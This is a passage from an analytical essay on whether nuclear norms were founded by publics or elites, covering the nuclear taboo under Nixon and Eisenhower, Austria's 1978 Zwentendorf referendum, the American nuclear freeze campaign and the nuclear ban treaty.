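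Richard Nixon, by contrast, showed no sign of thinking nuclear weapons were wrong. He wrote that before his inauguration he had considered a knockout blow against North Vietnam, either bombing its dikes or using nuclear weapons, but decided against it because the domestic and international uproar would have damaged his foreign policy. In the autumn of 1969 his staff planned a massive attack called Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge demonstrations that October. Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons strongly constrained him.

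That may overstate the role of the nuclear taboo in particular. The demonstrators were protesting against the war, and Nixon had kept the plan secret even from his secretaries of state and defense. He also expected the same uproar over bombing dikes, which would not have required a nuclear weapon. The episode is good evidence that a mobilised public can stop a president from escalating a war, but weaker evidence that the public was enforcing a rule against using nuclear weapons.

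### The Gulf War

When the United States fought Iraq in 1991, American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, but top officials hardly considered using them. President George H.W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. A civilian at the Pentagon recalled that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset".

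Officials in the Gulf War may have behaved this way because they took the rule against using nuclear weapons for granted, or because they expected to win easily without the bomb. They did believe they didn't need it. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because it had come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate and had built up other forces instead. But she grants that nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union could also explain that build-up. The Gulf War is therefore consistent with a deep taboo but is only weak evidence for one.

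### Wargames

American leaders have almost never used nuclear weapons (Ludvik 2019, *Article Review 120*), so historians have few decisions to compare. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, therefore turned to the declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials played through possible nuclear wars. He examined whether the players were willing to use nuclear weapons in different scenarios, and the reasons they gave.

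The players decided not to launch nuclear attacks because they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, and also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. None of these reasons is moral. Avoiding retaliation and preferring more effective weapons are ordinary calculations, and Tannenwald would call the worry about reputation instrumental.

Pauly's evidence has an advantage over most surveys because the players were the kind of people who advise presidents, and they had to give each other reasons. But nobody dies in a wargame, and players can hold back without risking defeat in a real war. Organisers seldom run exactly the same scenario twice, so it is hard to tell what changed a player's mind. The evidence is also limited because all the players were American and the games took place during the Cold War.

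Officials can have moral concerns even when such records contain no moral language, however. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the political-military games that RAND ran in the 1950s, reports that many of the staff had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War and that few were cavalier about nuclear war. Strategists like these may have had scruples that they expressed in the professional language of targets and risks.

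### Asking legislators and officials

Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) gave representative samples of British citizens and members of parliament the same hypothetical scenario and asked whether they would support a nuclear or a chemical strike. The parliamentarians were significantly more averse to both. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, a survey of German citizens and parliamentarians, also supported several hypothesized differences between the two groups, including some on nuclear use. Logan thinks such gaps arise because nuclear weapons have low salience for the public and most people know little about them.

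The political scientist Joshua Kertzer is more skeptical about gaps of this sort. His meta-analysis, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), pools the results of many earlier studies. According to PoliSciData's *Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior?*, it finds that scholars have probably overestimated the differences. In the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer argues that scholars exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. He accepts that their attitudes differ, but traces many of the differences to the make-up of the two groups rather than to what elites know about the subject.

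His article covers political behavior in general, so it does not refute surveys that asked legislators about nuclear strikes and found a gap between them and the public. But it suggests a different explanation for the gap. If members of parliament dislike nuclear weapons because they are, say, better educated than the average voter, then voters of the same background probably dislike the weapons as much, and the aversion does not come from holding office. The aversion would still restrain officials who had it, but voters could elect people who lack it. And if elites respond to a scenario much as everybody else does, a large enough military advantage might lead officials who now oppose a nuclear strike to support one.

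Smetana and Vranka's *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees, offers some direct evidence that public opinion can sway officials. The Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), reports that public support made these respondents significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had none. It also affected their beliefs about whether a national leader would order a strike. Most of the respondents will never advise on such an order, and a survey lacks the pressure of a real decision. Still, a taboo should hold regardless of what voters think, so at least part of the restraint among officials seems to depend on their belief that the public shares it.

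Leaders may be wrong about how the public would react to a nuclear strike. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys taken between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite and 13,687 members of the public. The elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. The study concerns foreign policy generally, but a president could make a similar mistake about a nuclear strike and hold back for fear of outrage that most voters would not feel.

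### Do leaders need a taboo at all?

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an overview of this research, describes two families of explanation for non-use, one based on the risk of nuclear retaliation and the other on moral constraint. An article in War on the Rocks supports the first, arguing that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike because the other side would obviously strike back. The risk of retaliation is probably enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could retaliate, but it does not explain American restraint in Korea or Vietnam. Tannenwald points out that it also does not explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

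Lack of military usefulness explains restraint in more cases, including Truman's, when bombs and targets were scarce, and the Gulf War, which was won easily. But it doesn't explain restraint when the people in charge thought the weapons would help. Eisenhower thought so in 1953, and the Joint Chiefs told him that using them outside Korea would be highly advantageous. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have been decisive against ports, bridges and airfields in Vietnam, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused.

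Scott Sagan prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep up out of prudence because they fear setting a precedent. T.V. Paul also calls it a tradition, but bases it on states' concern for their reputation. Fear of a precedent does not fit the early record well, since Tannenwald found little sign that anyone in the Korean War worried about showing other countries that nuclear weapons were usable. Paul's explanation fits that record very well, because Dulles warned in 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had once seen Germany.

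A skeptic can therefore explain most of the record without an elite taboo. Fear of retaliation can explain the superpowers' restraint, doubts about the weapons' usefulness can explain the Joint Chiefs' restraint in 1950 and restraint in the Gulf, and concern for reputation can explain Eisenhower's and Nixon's. The evidence of moral refusal is good for Truman, who had ordered the only two nuclear attacks in history, and for senior officials of the Kennedy and Johnson years, although prudence also favored restraint in these cases. That is a smaller group than the phrase "elite taboo" suggests. The reputational explanation still relies partly on norms, because a leader's reputation suffers only if other people disapprove of what he has done.

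### Where the disapproval came from

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces much of this disapproval to people outside government. In 1945 the American public was as comfortable with the bomb as its leaders were. Opinion changed after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, as scientists and campaigners told the public that nuclear tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world. Strontium-90, which can cause cancer, had already turned up in milk products. Protesters in North America, Western Europe and Japan circulated petitions, broke into weapons sites and sailed boats into test zones. Their efforts led people to see the bomb less as a large explosive and more as a kind of poison. By the mid-1950s American polls were beginning to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders held that view.

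(Tannenwald adds that these majorities have lasted ever since. They sit oddly beside the recent survey experiments, but someone can easily reject first use as a general policy and then accept it in a story about 20,000 dying soldiers.)

The Eisenhower administration tried to overcome public opposition to nuclear weapons, but its campaign had failed by the end of the decade. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like any other munitions, and Dulles spent the next five years arguing in speeches and articles that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. The American and other Western governments monitored peace groups and suppressed information about radiation. In 1958, when advisers praised the latest thermonuclear weapons, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was more powerful in obliging the United States to follow certain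 policies. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, and in 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere.

On this account, leaders adopted the norm only after the public forced them to. Kennedy's officials arrived in 1961 already disliking Eisenhower's plans for massive nuclear retaliation. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons by joining a treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1978 it made a political but not legally binding promise not to use them against non-nuclear states that had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Elite uptake had thus progressed from private words to a binding commitment, though the United States never fully gave up the option of first use.

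The Eisenhower years come close to a case of the public alone restraining its leaders. The administration had nuclear weapons and a motive to use them. It voiced its resentment of the prohibition in private, but did not break it in eight years, through the Korean War and crises in Indochina and the Taiwan Strait.

Mass protests against nuclear weapons cannot have started the taboo on using them, because Dulles was already complaining about the taboo early in 1953, before the hydrogen bomb test that set off the mass movement. Some popular pressure did exist by then. In 1950, 500 million people around the world signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which the Soviet Union promoted to discredit American weapons. Elites had also done a good deal to set the bomb apart. Truman had kept it out of military custody from 1946, and in 1948 a United Nations commission had classed atomic weapons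 with poison gas and germ warfare as weapons of mass destruction. Tannenwald allows that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

It is also unclear whose opinion held Eisenhower back. In 1958 he estimated that two-thirds of the world but only half of Americans opposed his nuclear policy, so by his own estimate he did not face a clear majority at home. Allied governments added to the pressure. In 1950 the British prime minister had hurried to Washington after Truman hinted that he might use the bomb, and in 1957 Dulles cited the religious objections of the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. Soviet leaders, who did not answer to voters, also did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan.

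When the public put pressure on leaders, it did so through organised minorities who marched, petitioned and found scientists to speak for them. This happened again in 1977 and 1978, when a revived movement turned opinion against the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast, and President Carter decided not to build it. Eisenhower and Carter gave way to people who had shown that they cared about the subject, which a majority in an opinion poll may not have done.

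## Austria's 1978 vote against nuclear power

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent not to open the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. The resulting rule is probably the strongest candidate anywhere for a norm that a public founded against its own elites, because the government, the trade unions and the employers all wanted the plant to open. However, the rule concerns electricity, and Austria never had nuclear weapons.

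### A plant that hardly anyone opposed

The conservative People's Party, governing alone, approved the plant in 1969, according to the House of Austrian History's page *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*. The energy plan included three such plants. Construction began in 1972 on a reactor of about 700 megawatts, enough to supply roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

In *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer (2014) traces the project to the postwar consensus between the People's Party and the Social Democrats, who made economic policy together with the unions and employers' associations. They expected cheap power, growth and jobs. The electricity companies were more hesitant at first, since Austria had no uranium and could still expand its cheap hydropower. In the early 1970s more than half the people in the region favored the plant, and over 30 percent didn't mind either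 way.

Opposition began in scattered places. About 200 people joined a protest drive to Zwentendorf in 1970. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, campaigners fought a planned Swiss reactor at Rüthi, a few kilometres over the border. The province's main newspaper supported them, some 20,000 people demonstrated, and the federal government felt obliged to oppose the Swiss reactor while it was building its own. The early protesters were mostly conservative nature lovers. Left-wing groups joined them in the mid-1970s, and in 1976 the opponents formed a national network.

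That autumn the government organised public information evenings, believing that people feared nuclear power because they knew too little about it. Opponents filled the halls and loudly challenged the experts in front of reporters. In Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998), the political scientist Herbert Gottweis cites estimates that the movement involved about 500,000 people at its height. Austria had about five million voters.

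### Why Kreisky asked the voters

The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority in parliament and could have opened the plant without the other parties. But he did not want sole responsibility for a project that both large parties had started, so he insisted on having the People's Party's support. The party withdrew that support in 1977, according to hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

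The People's Party was divided, and its industrialists wanted the plant open. In the summer of 1978 its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks with Kreisky and settled on a position both wings could accept, which was to support nuclear power in principle but only once the safety questions had been answered. Bayer thinks Taus was also copying the Swedish opposition, which had made nuclear power an election issue in 1976. The small Freedom Party was also critical of nuclear power.

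Anti-nuclear activists and the Social Democrats' own youth wing had already proposed a referendum, and Kreisky had refused. Now it offered him a way out. Voters could not have called one themselves. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains that an ordinary law goes to a referendum only if a majority of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, decides to hold one. On 28 June 1978 the council passed a law allowing the plant to start up. The ballot, reprinted in Zeinhofer's *Volksabstimmungen*, asked whether that law should take effect. A majority for "no" would block the law, but it would not by itself ban anything.

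PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, later wrote in *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* that the strongest argument for opening the plant was the money already spent on it.

### Thirty thousand votes

Voters rejected the plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, a margin of 30,068, although polls had predicted a clear majority for it. Turnout was 64.1 percent, so fewer than a third of the electorate voted against the plant.

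Vorarlberg decided the result, voting 84.4 percent against the plant, with 87,000 more "no" votes than "yes" votes. The rest of Austria favored opening it by about 57,000 votes, and Lower Austria, the province where it stands, narrowly voted in favor. Vorarlberg had been through years of protest over the Swiss reactor, and a newspaper there opposed nuclear power throughout. As with American nuclear testing in the 1950s, an organized minority with strong feelings seems to have mattered more than a lukewarm majority.

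Party loyalty also influenced the vote, though it is hard to say in which direction. A few days before the vote, Kreisky told reporters he would not rule out resigning if he lost. The political scientist Anton Pelinka writes in an abstract of *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (1983) that the campaign had indirectly become a contest between government and opposition. A popular explanation of the result is that conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power voted no to get rid of Kreisky. Bayer gives more weight to conservatives who did not vote. The People's Party had told its supporters to follow their consciences, and turnout was low in many of its strongholds.

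Heinz Stockinger, a campaigner against the plant, argues in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* that Kreisky's hint helped the "yes" side. He relies on a survey of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980, in which 52.5 percent said they would vote against Zwentendorf if the referendum were held again. Among those certain to vote, however, 51.4 percent were in favor. The pollsters attributed this to the many opponents who were Social Democrats and would rather stay at home than vote against their party's line. Both majorities are within the survey's margin of error, and answers from 1980 can't establish why people stayed at home in 1978. Still, the survey is a useful warning that a majority against something in a poll can lose the vote if opponents care less about the issue than about their party.

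### How the result became a rule

On 15 December 1978, forty days after the vote, parliament unanimously passed a law known as the *Atomsperrgesetz*, or nuclear prohibition act. Under its text, as quoted in a court decision published by the legal database Jusline, nobody may build a plant in Austria to generate electricity by nuclear fission or start up one that already exists. Parliament's response went further than the vote, in which the public had rejected a law mainly about one plant.

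The commitment was binding, but it did not mean that the politicians had changed their minds. An election was a few months off, and Bayer infers from the unanimous vote that no party expected to benefit from the issue. The Social Democrats won 51 percent in May 1979, the best result in their history, so the referendum defeat had evidently done them little harm. Even in the debate on the ban, Josef Wille, a Social Democratic deputy and metalworkers' union official, pointed out that another referendum could reopen the question. Both large parties agreed that only a new referendum could overturn the old one. In Hart's terms, they obeyed the ban on nuclear power, but the rule they accepted was about who had the right to lift it.

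Supporters of nuclear power soon tried to get the ban lifted. In 1980 the unions led a fairly successful petition for nuclear power, and Bayer reports that polls in the first half of the decade showed a clear shift toward it. Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, asked parliament for a second referendum. One of his deputies argued that more than 350 nuclear plants were operating worldwide and that none had ever had a catastrophe.

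On 21 March 1985 the motion for a new referendum won by 91 votes to 90, but it failed because the Social Democrats had committed themselves to going ahead only with a two-thirds majority. The constitution required only a simple majority to put an ordinary law to the voters. The People's Party voted against the motion as a bloc, although many in the party supported nuclear power. Bayer finds it plausible that the party's leaders did not want to hand the government a victory. That same month the plant's shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about one billion euros.

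Thirteen months later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Rain washed radioactive dust out of the air over Austria, and 336 measuring stations recorded raised radiation levels, according to *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a dossier by the Austrian parliament's staff (Parlamentsdirektion). In early May 1986, within days of learning how bad the accident was, both leading presidential candidates, the mayor of Vienna and Sinowatz himself declared Zwentendorf finished. Müller's *Austria* (2017) describes how the parties were soon competing over which was better at fighting nuclear plants in neighboring countries.

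In 1999 parliament moved the ban into the constitution. The new law, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), also forbids nuclear weapons on Austrian soil and most transport of fissile material. The committee proposed it unanimously. Its report, the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), says the change was made so that only a two-thirds majority could abandon the policy in future. The report also claims that Austrian governments had followed a clear anti-nuclear policy ever since the referendum, which is false for 1985. It says the policy had broad public support but gives no figures.

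Austrian leaders now not only obey the ban on nuclear power but accept it in Hart's sense. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) reports that Chancellor Sebastian Kurz called nuclear power neither sustainable nor safe, and tried without success to persuade the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia to phase out their reactors. Austria also resisted the European Union's decision to classify nuclear power as environmentally sustainable.

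### Did the public found this norm?

Austria meets most of the requirements for a case in which the public founded a norm without elites. Elites had strong motives to open the plant and the means to do so, since it was complete and the fuel had arrived by helicopter in January 1978. The restraint has also lasted through many changes of government. But Austria does not meet the requirement that elite uptake be absent, because elites made a binding commitment within six weeks of the vote. The referendum is better described as a means of forcing elite uptake, although elite acceptance took more than seven years and a nuclear disaster.

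Between the ban and Chernobyl, the governing party obeyed a rule that it openly wanted to change. Mass support can't fully explain its obedience, because public opinion was moving against the ban. The politicians held back because of the law, their promise not to reverse the vote without another one, and a quarrel between the parties.

Bayer concludes that the anti-nuclear consensus came mostly from the top down, through the parties, because the movement had practically disappeared after the referendum. His account is a good corrective to the patriotic version, in which the Austrian people rose up in 1978 and never wavered, but it probably gives the voters too little credit. If 16,000 of them had voted the other way, the Zwentendorf plant might well have been running for years by the time of Chernobyl, with a workforce to defend it and customers using its electricity. The vote kept the plant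 shut until the politicians had a reason of their own to reject it. Müller also gives public opinion a larger role, arguing that the parties changed their positions several times in response to it.

### What made it work

Only one plant had to be stopped, and it had not yet started operating. In 1982, a court rejected the owners' claim for compensation, noting that they had not received their start-up permit when the ban became law, according to a decision on Jusline. The loss was large, but the owners knew its size and would bear it only once.

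Austria's parliament could settle the matter alone, without worrying about what other countries were doing. Austria gave up some electricity by leaving the Zwentendorf plant idle, but it did not fall behind a rival or expose itself to attack, even though Switzerland and West Germany had reactors. It therefore did not face Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma.

Austria also had other sources of power. It could keep expanding its hydropower, and the electricity companies built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor. Radio reports from 1976 had predicted terrible consequences for the electricity supply if the nuclear plant stayed shut, according to Österreichische Mediathek, the national audiovisual archive.

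Finally, the vote had legal force and the government had promised to respect it, unlike the ballots of the American nuclear freeze campaign, which were mostly advisory. Of all the conditions, this one depended most on elites. Only parliament could call the referendum, and it did so because the two large parties disagreed about the plant. If Taus had supported the plant in 1978, Kreisky would not have needed to ask the voters, and it would probably have opened despite the same number of opponents.

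Italy fits the pattern only in part. Italian citizens can force a referendum on repealing a law by collecting 500,000 signatures, so they depend less on a split among the parties. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, they voted by large majorities to remove laws that helped the government build nuclear plants, and Italy closed its remaining reactors within three years. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster. Both majorities were far bigger than Austria's, and both times the government complied. But Italian leaders never accepted the prohibition as Austrian leaders did, and in 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill to bring back nuclear power.

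## The American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

In the early 1980s about seven in ten Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won nearly every ballot it contested. But American voters could not bind their government as Austrian voters had in 1978, and the two superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

### The proposal

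In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, founded a small institute in Massachusetts to study disarmament. Peace groups were then campaigning for the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. That December, Forsberg told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

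In her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind by stopping, and reductions could come later. The version on the California ballot in 1982 added that both sides must be able to check compliance.

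President Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed one in 1979. Forsberg contributed a plan for building support, first among peace groups, then among large interest groups and the general public, and only then in elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts took the freeze to voters without waiting for that wider support, and in November 1980 they won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it.

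### Crowds, polls and ballots

On 12 June 1982, freeze supporters gathered in New York for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history of the movement, gives about 750,000.

Support was similarly high in national polls. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent supported freezing both countries' arsenals at current levels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, which Wittner says was virtually unchanged from the year before. Many of these people had probably not thought about the freeze for long. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar cites a March 1982 Newsweek poll in which 60 percent favored a freeze but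 43 percent were unaware of the campaign for one.

Wisconsin voted for a freeze in September 1982. Nine more states voted on one in November, and only Arizona rejected it. Of the cities and counties that voted that autumn, only three rejected the freeze. About 18 million people took part in all, and the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch counts 10.7 million of them, or 60 percent, in favor. The freeze won 66 percent of the vote in New Jersey but only 52 percent in California, where supporters spent about $2 million on advertising.

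These votes did not commit anyone to a freeze. New Jersey's vote only directed a state official to send the result to the president and the leaders of Congress. Arizona's measure, which failed, would have required the governor to write a letter.

### What Congress did

By November 1983 the freeze had endorsements from more than 370 city councils, one or both houses of 23 state legislatures, most of the large churches and 25 national labor unions. The Democratic Party put it in its 1984 platform. But Congress and the president decide how many missiles the country builds, so the uptake that mattered had to come from them.

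Senators Mark Hatfield and Edward Kennedy announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar one in June, but on 5 August the full House replaced it with a call for a freeze only after the United States and the Soviet Union had sharply cut their strategic forces to equal levels. Supporters of an immediate freeze lost by two votes, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, broadcast that October. President Reagan had endorsed a proposal much like the substitute, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

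The next year, on 4 May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it told American negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but left them to decide "when and how" to achieve one. Shortly before the final vote, Reagan's supporters had added an amendment under which any freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called the resolution non-binding and largely symbolic, and reported that Reagan would almost certainly veto it if the Senate agreed. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected a similar resolution that autumn.

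The House vote was therefore elite uptake only in words. Congress came closest to action that required a sacrifice in December 1982, when it refused Reagan's request to start manufacturing the MX, a missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with this refusal and claimed that no modern president had ever lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation before. But Congress had only delayed the money. Soon after the House passed the freeze resolution, Congress authorized funds for the MX, and many members evidently voted for both. Maar takes the authorization as proof that Congress's allegiance to the freeze was more rhetorical than real.

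### The administration's campaign

Reagan's staff took the movement seriously. According to Wittner, David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defense plans. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, sent a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies around the country to argue against the freeze. White House staff also lobbied the governor of Wisconsin before the state voted on the freeze.

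Reagan argued that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail and remove the Soviet Union's incentive to negotiate reductions. He also said foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that FBI and CIA officials said there was no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it.

In private, the president's advisers were less hostile. One, James Cicconi, argued in 1982 that unless the administration adopted the language of a freeze, it would not co-opt any significant part of the movement. Another, Red Cavaney, warned on 16 April 1982 that it might be best not to deride people whose belief in the freeze could be strongly rooted in morality. The next day Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them.

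### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

The timing is consistent with the movement having caused the speech, though Cavaney's memo does not prove it. Such memos, which White House staff wrote for each other rather than for posterity, are the best evidence for Wittner's view that the movement forced the administration to reverse its rhetoric. Before 1982 members of the administration had talked openly of fighting and winning a nuclear war, but in his 1985 inaugural address Reagan called for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

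Wittner argues that policy changed as well. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also credits protest with pushing the administration toward negotiation. Wittner's most striking evidence is Reagan's remark to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," Reagan said, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan was plainly thinking about politics, but he would hardly have considered this response to political pressure unless he also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

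The case for the freeze campaign's influence is weaker when it comes to the opening of arms talks. Reagan committed to negotiating over missiles in Europe in May 1981, when the freeze was still a local campaign with little support in Washington. He later recalled that his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had wanted early talks partly because of feeling in West Germany and other European countries, according to History News Network. So protest probably helped bring about these talks, but it was mostly European protest, and allied governments passed the pressure on to Washington.

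The content of Reagan's policy is harder still to credit to the freeze campaign. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks Freeman exaggerates what activists achieved. He points out that the administration held throughout to the "zero option", under which both countries would eliminate their ground-based intermediate-range missiles instead of freezing them. It also put hundreds of new missiles into Western Europe, which a freeze would have prevented, and then traded them away in the 1987 treaty that abolished this class of weapon. In Griffith's account, the United States got its treaty partly because it had ignored the movement. Wittner, at an event described by the Wilson Center, claimed that protest had helped make the zero option attractive in the first place. Even so, the administration adopted a different policy from the one the freeze campaign wanted.

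Reagan's admirers credit American military strength with ending the arms race. "The Russians couldn't keep up and it destroyed them," George Bush said, as quoted by ZNetwork, adding that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers." Nobody can check what would have happened under a freeze. Their argument also does not explain why Reagan's language softened in 1982, when the build-up had just begun.

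Others point to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in Moscow in March 1985. Reagan reached no important arms agreement with Moscow before then, although the two countries had made agreements in the 1970s. Wittner accepts that Gorbachev was indispensable but argues that the movement had converted him. Gorbachev met Western activists often, halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of the antiwar movements. He had an obvious interest in flattering Western peace activists, but stopping the tests was a sacrifice, so his commitment was probably sincere. If Wittner is right, American campaigners had more influence on Gorbachev, who did not need their votes, than on their own president.

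The movement may also have helped to produce a weapons program. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous July as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Reagan wanted a shield anyway because he hated the idea of relying on retaliation, but Maar thinks it let him take over the movement's moral appeal by promising to protect people from nuclear weapons while continuing to build them.

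The movement very likely changed what Reagan said about nuclear war and may have made him more eager to negotiate, but there is little sign that it made him accept a rule against building more weapons.

### How firm was the support?

In the New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent of respondents supported a freeze, but support fell to 30 percent for a freeze that would give the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength.

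The fall in support does not necessarily mean that people's opinions were shallow. Forsberg had proposed a freeze between equals, and people can sensibly support that while rejecting a freeze that would leave their country behind. Bicchieri's norm-followers also cooperate only when they expect the other side to. But the fall made the majority easy to attack, because the administration was arguing that any freeze in the early 1980s would lock in a Soviet lead. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, published just after the November ballots, made the same argument and added that verification would be highly difficult, if not impossible. Few voters could count Soviet warheads themselves, so whether they supported a freeze in practice depended on which experts and politicians they believed.

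Some supporters seem never to have expected a freeze. Evangelical Christians favored one by more than three to one while also supporting Reagan. A pollster quoted in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) said that they took the question hypothetically. They thought a freeze would be wonderful if the Soviets agreed and allowed inspections on their territory, but did not think this was realistic.

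The administration's attacks on the movement may also have had some effect. In a poll for Time soon after the November ballots, 32 percent saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, and 54 percent thought it consisted mostly of people who had often protested before.

Voters who supported the freeze did not insist that their politicians support it. In western Massachusetts in 1980, the freeze won in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried. Californians approved the freeze in 1982 and, on the same day, elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate. The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 presidential election, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won about 59 percent of the vote.

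The polls allow a rough estimate of how many freeze supporters must have voted for Reagan. If 72 percent of voters still favored a freeze, the other 28 percent would have supplied less than half of his votes even if all of them had chosen him. The rest of his votes, about 31 percent of all votes cast, would have had to come from freeze supporters. Support may well have fallen by the election, since Maar thinks it waned after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. But it would have had to fall to about 41 percent for Reagan to win by as much as he did without any votes from freeze supporters.

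In a Los Angeles Times (1985) poll taken two months after the 1984 election, seven in ten respondents said they seldom or hardly ever worried about nuclear war. McFarlane had feared that the freeze could affect the election result, and this fear may have been the movement's main source of influence over the White House. After the election, politicians could see that they might refuse a freeze and still keep the votes of many people who wanted one.

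## The nuclear ban treaty and public opinion in the states that refuse it

The freeze campaign needed the agreement of the two governments with the largest nuclear arsenals and never got it. In the 2010s, new campaigners working with non-nuclear states set out to ban nuclear weapons without waiting for the countries that had them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, after fifty governments ratified it. Its members promise not to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They also may not host another country's weapons or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids.

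By the treaty's first review conference in late 2026, 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. None of them has joined the treaty, nor have any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 29 of the umbrella states in Europe, where the treaty has only five members: Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

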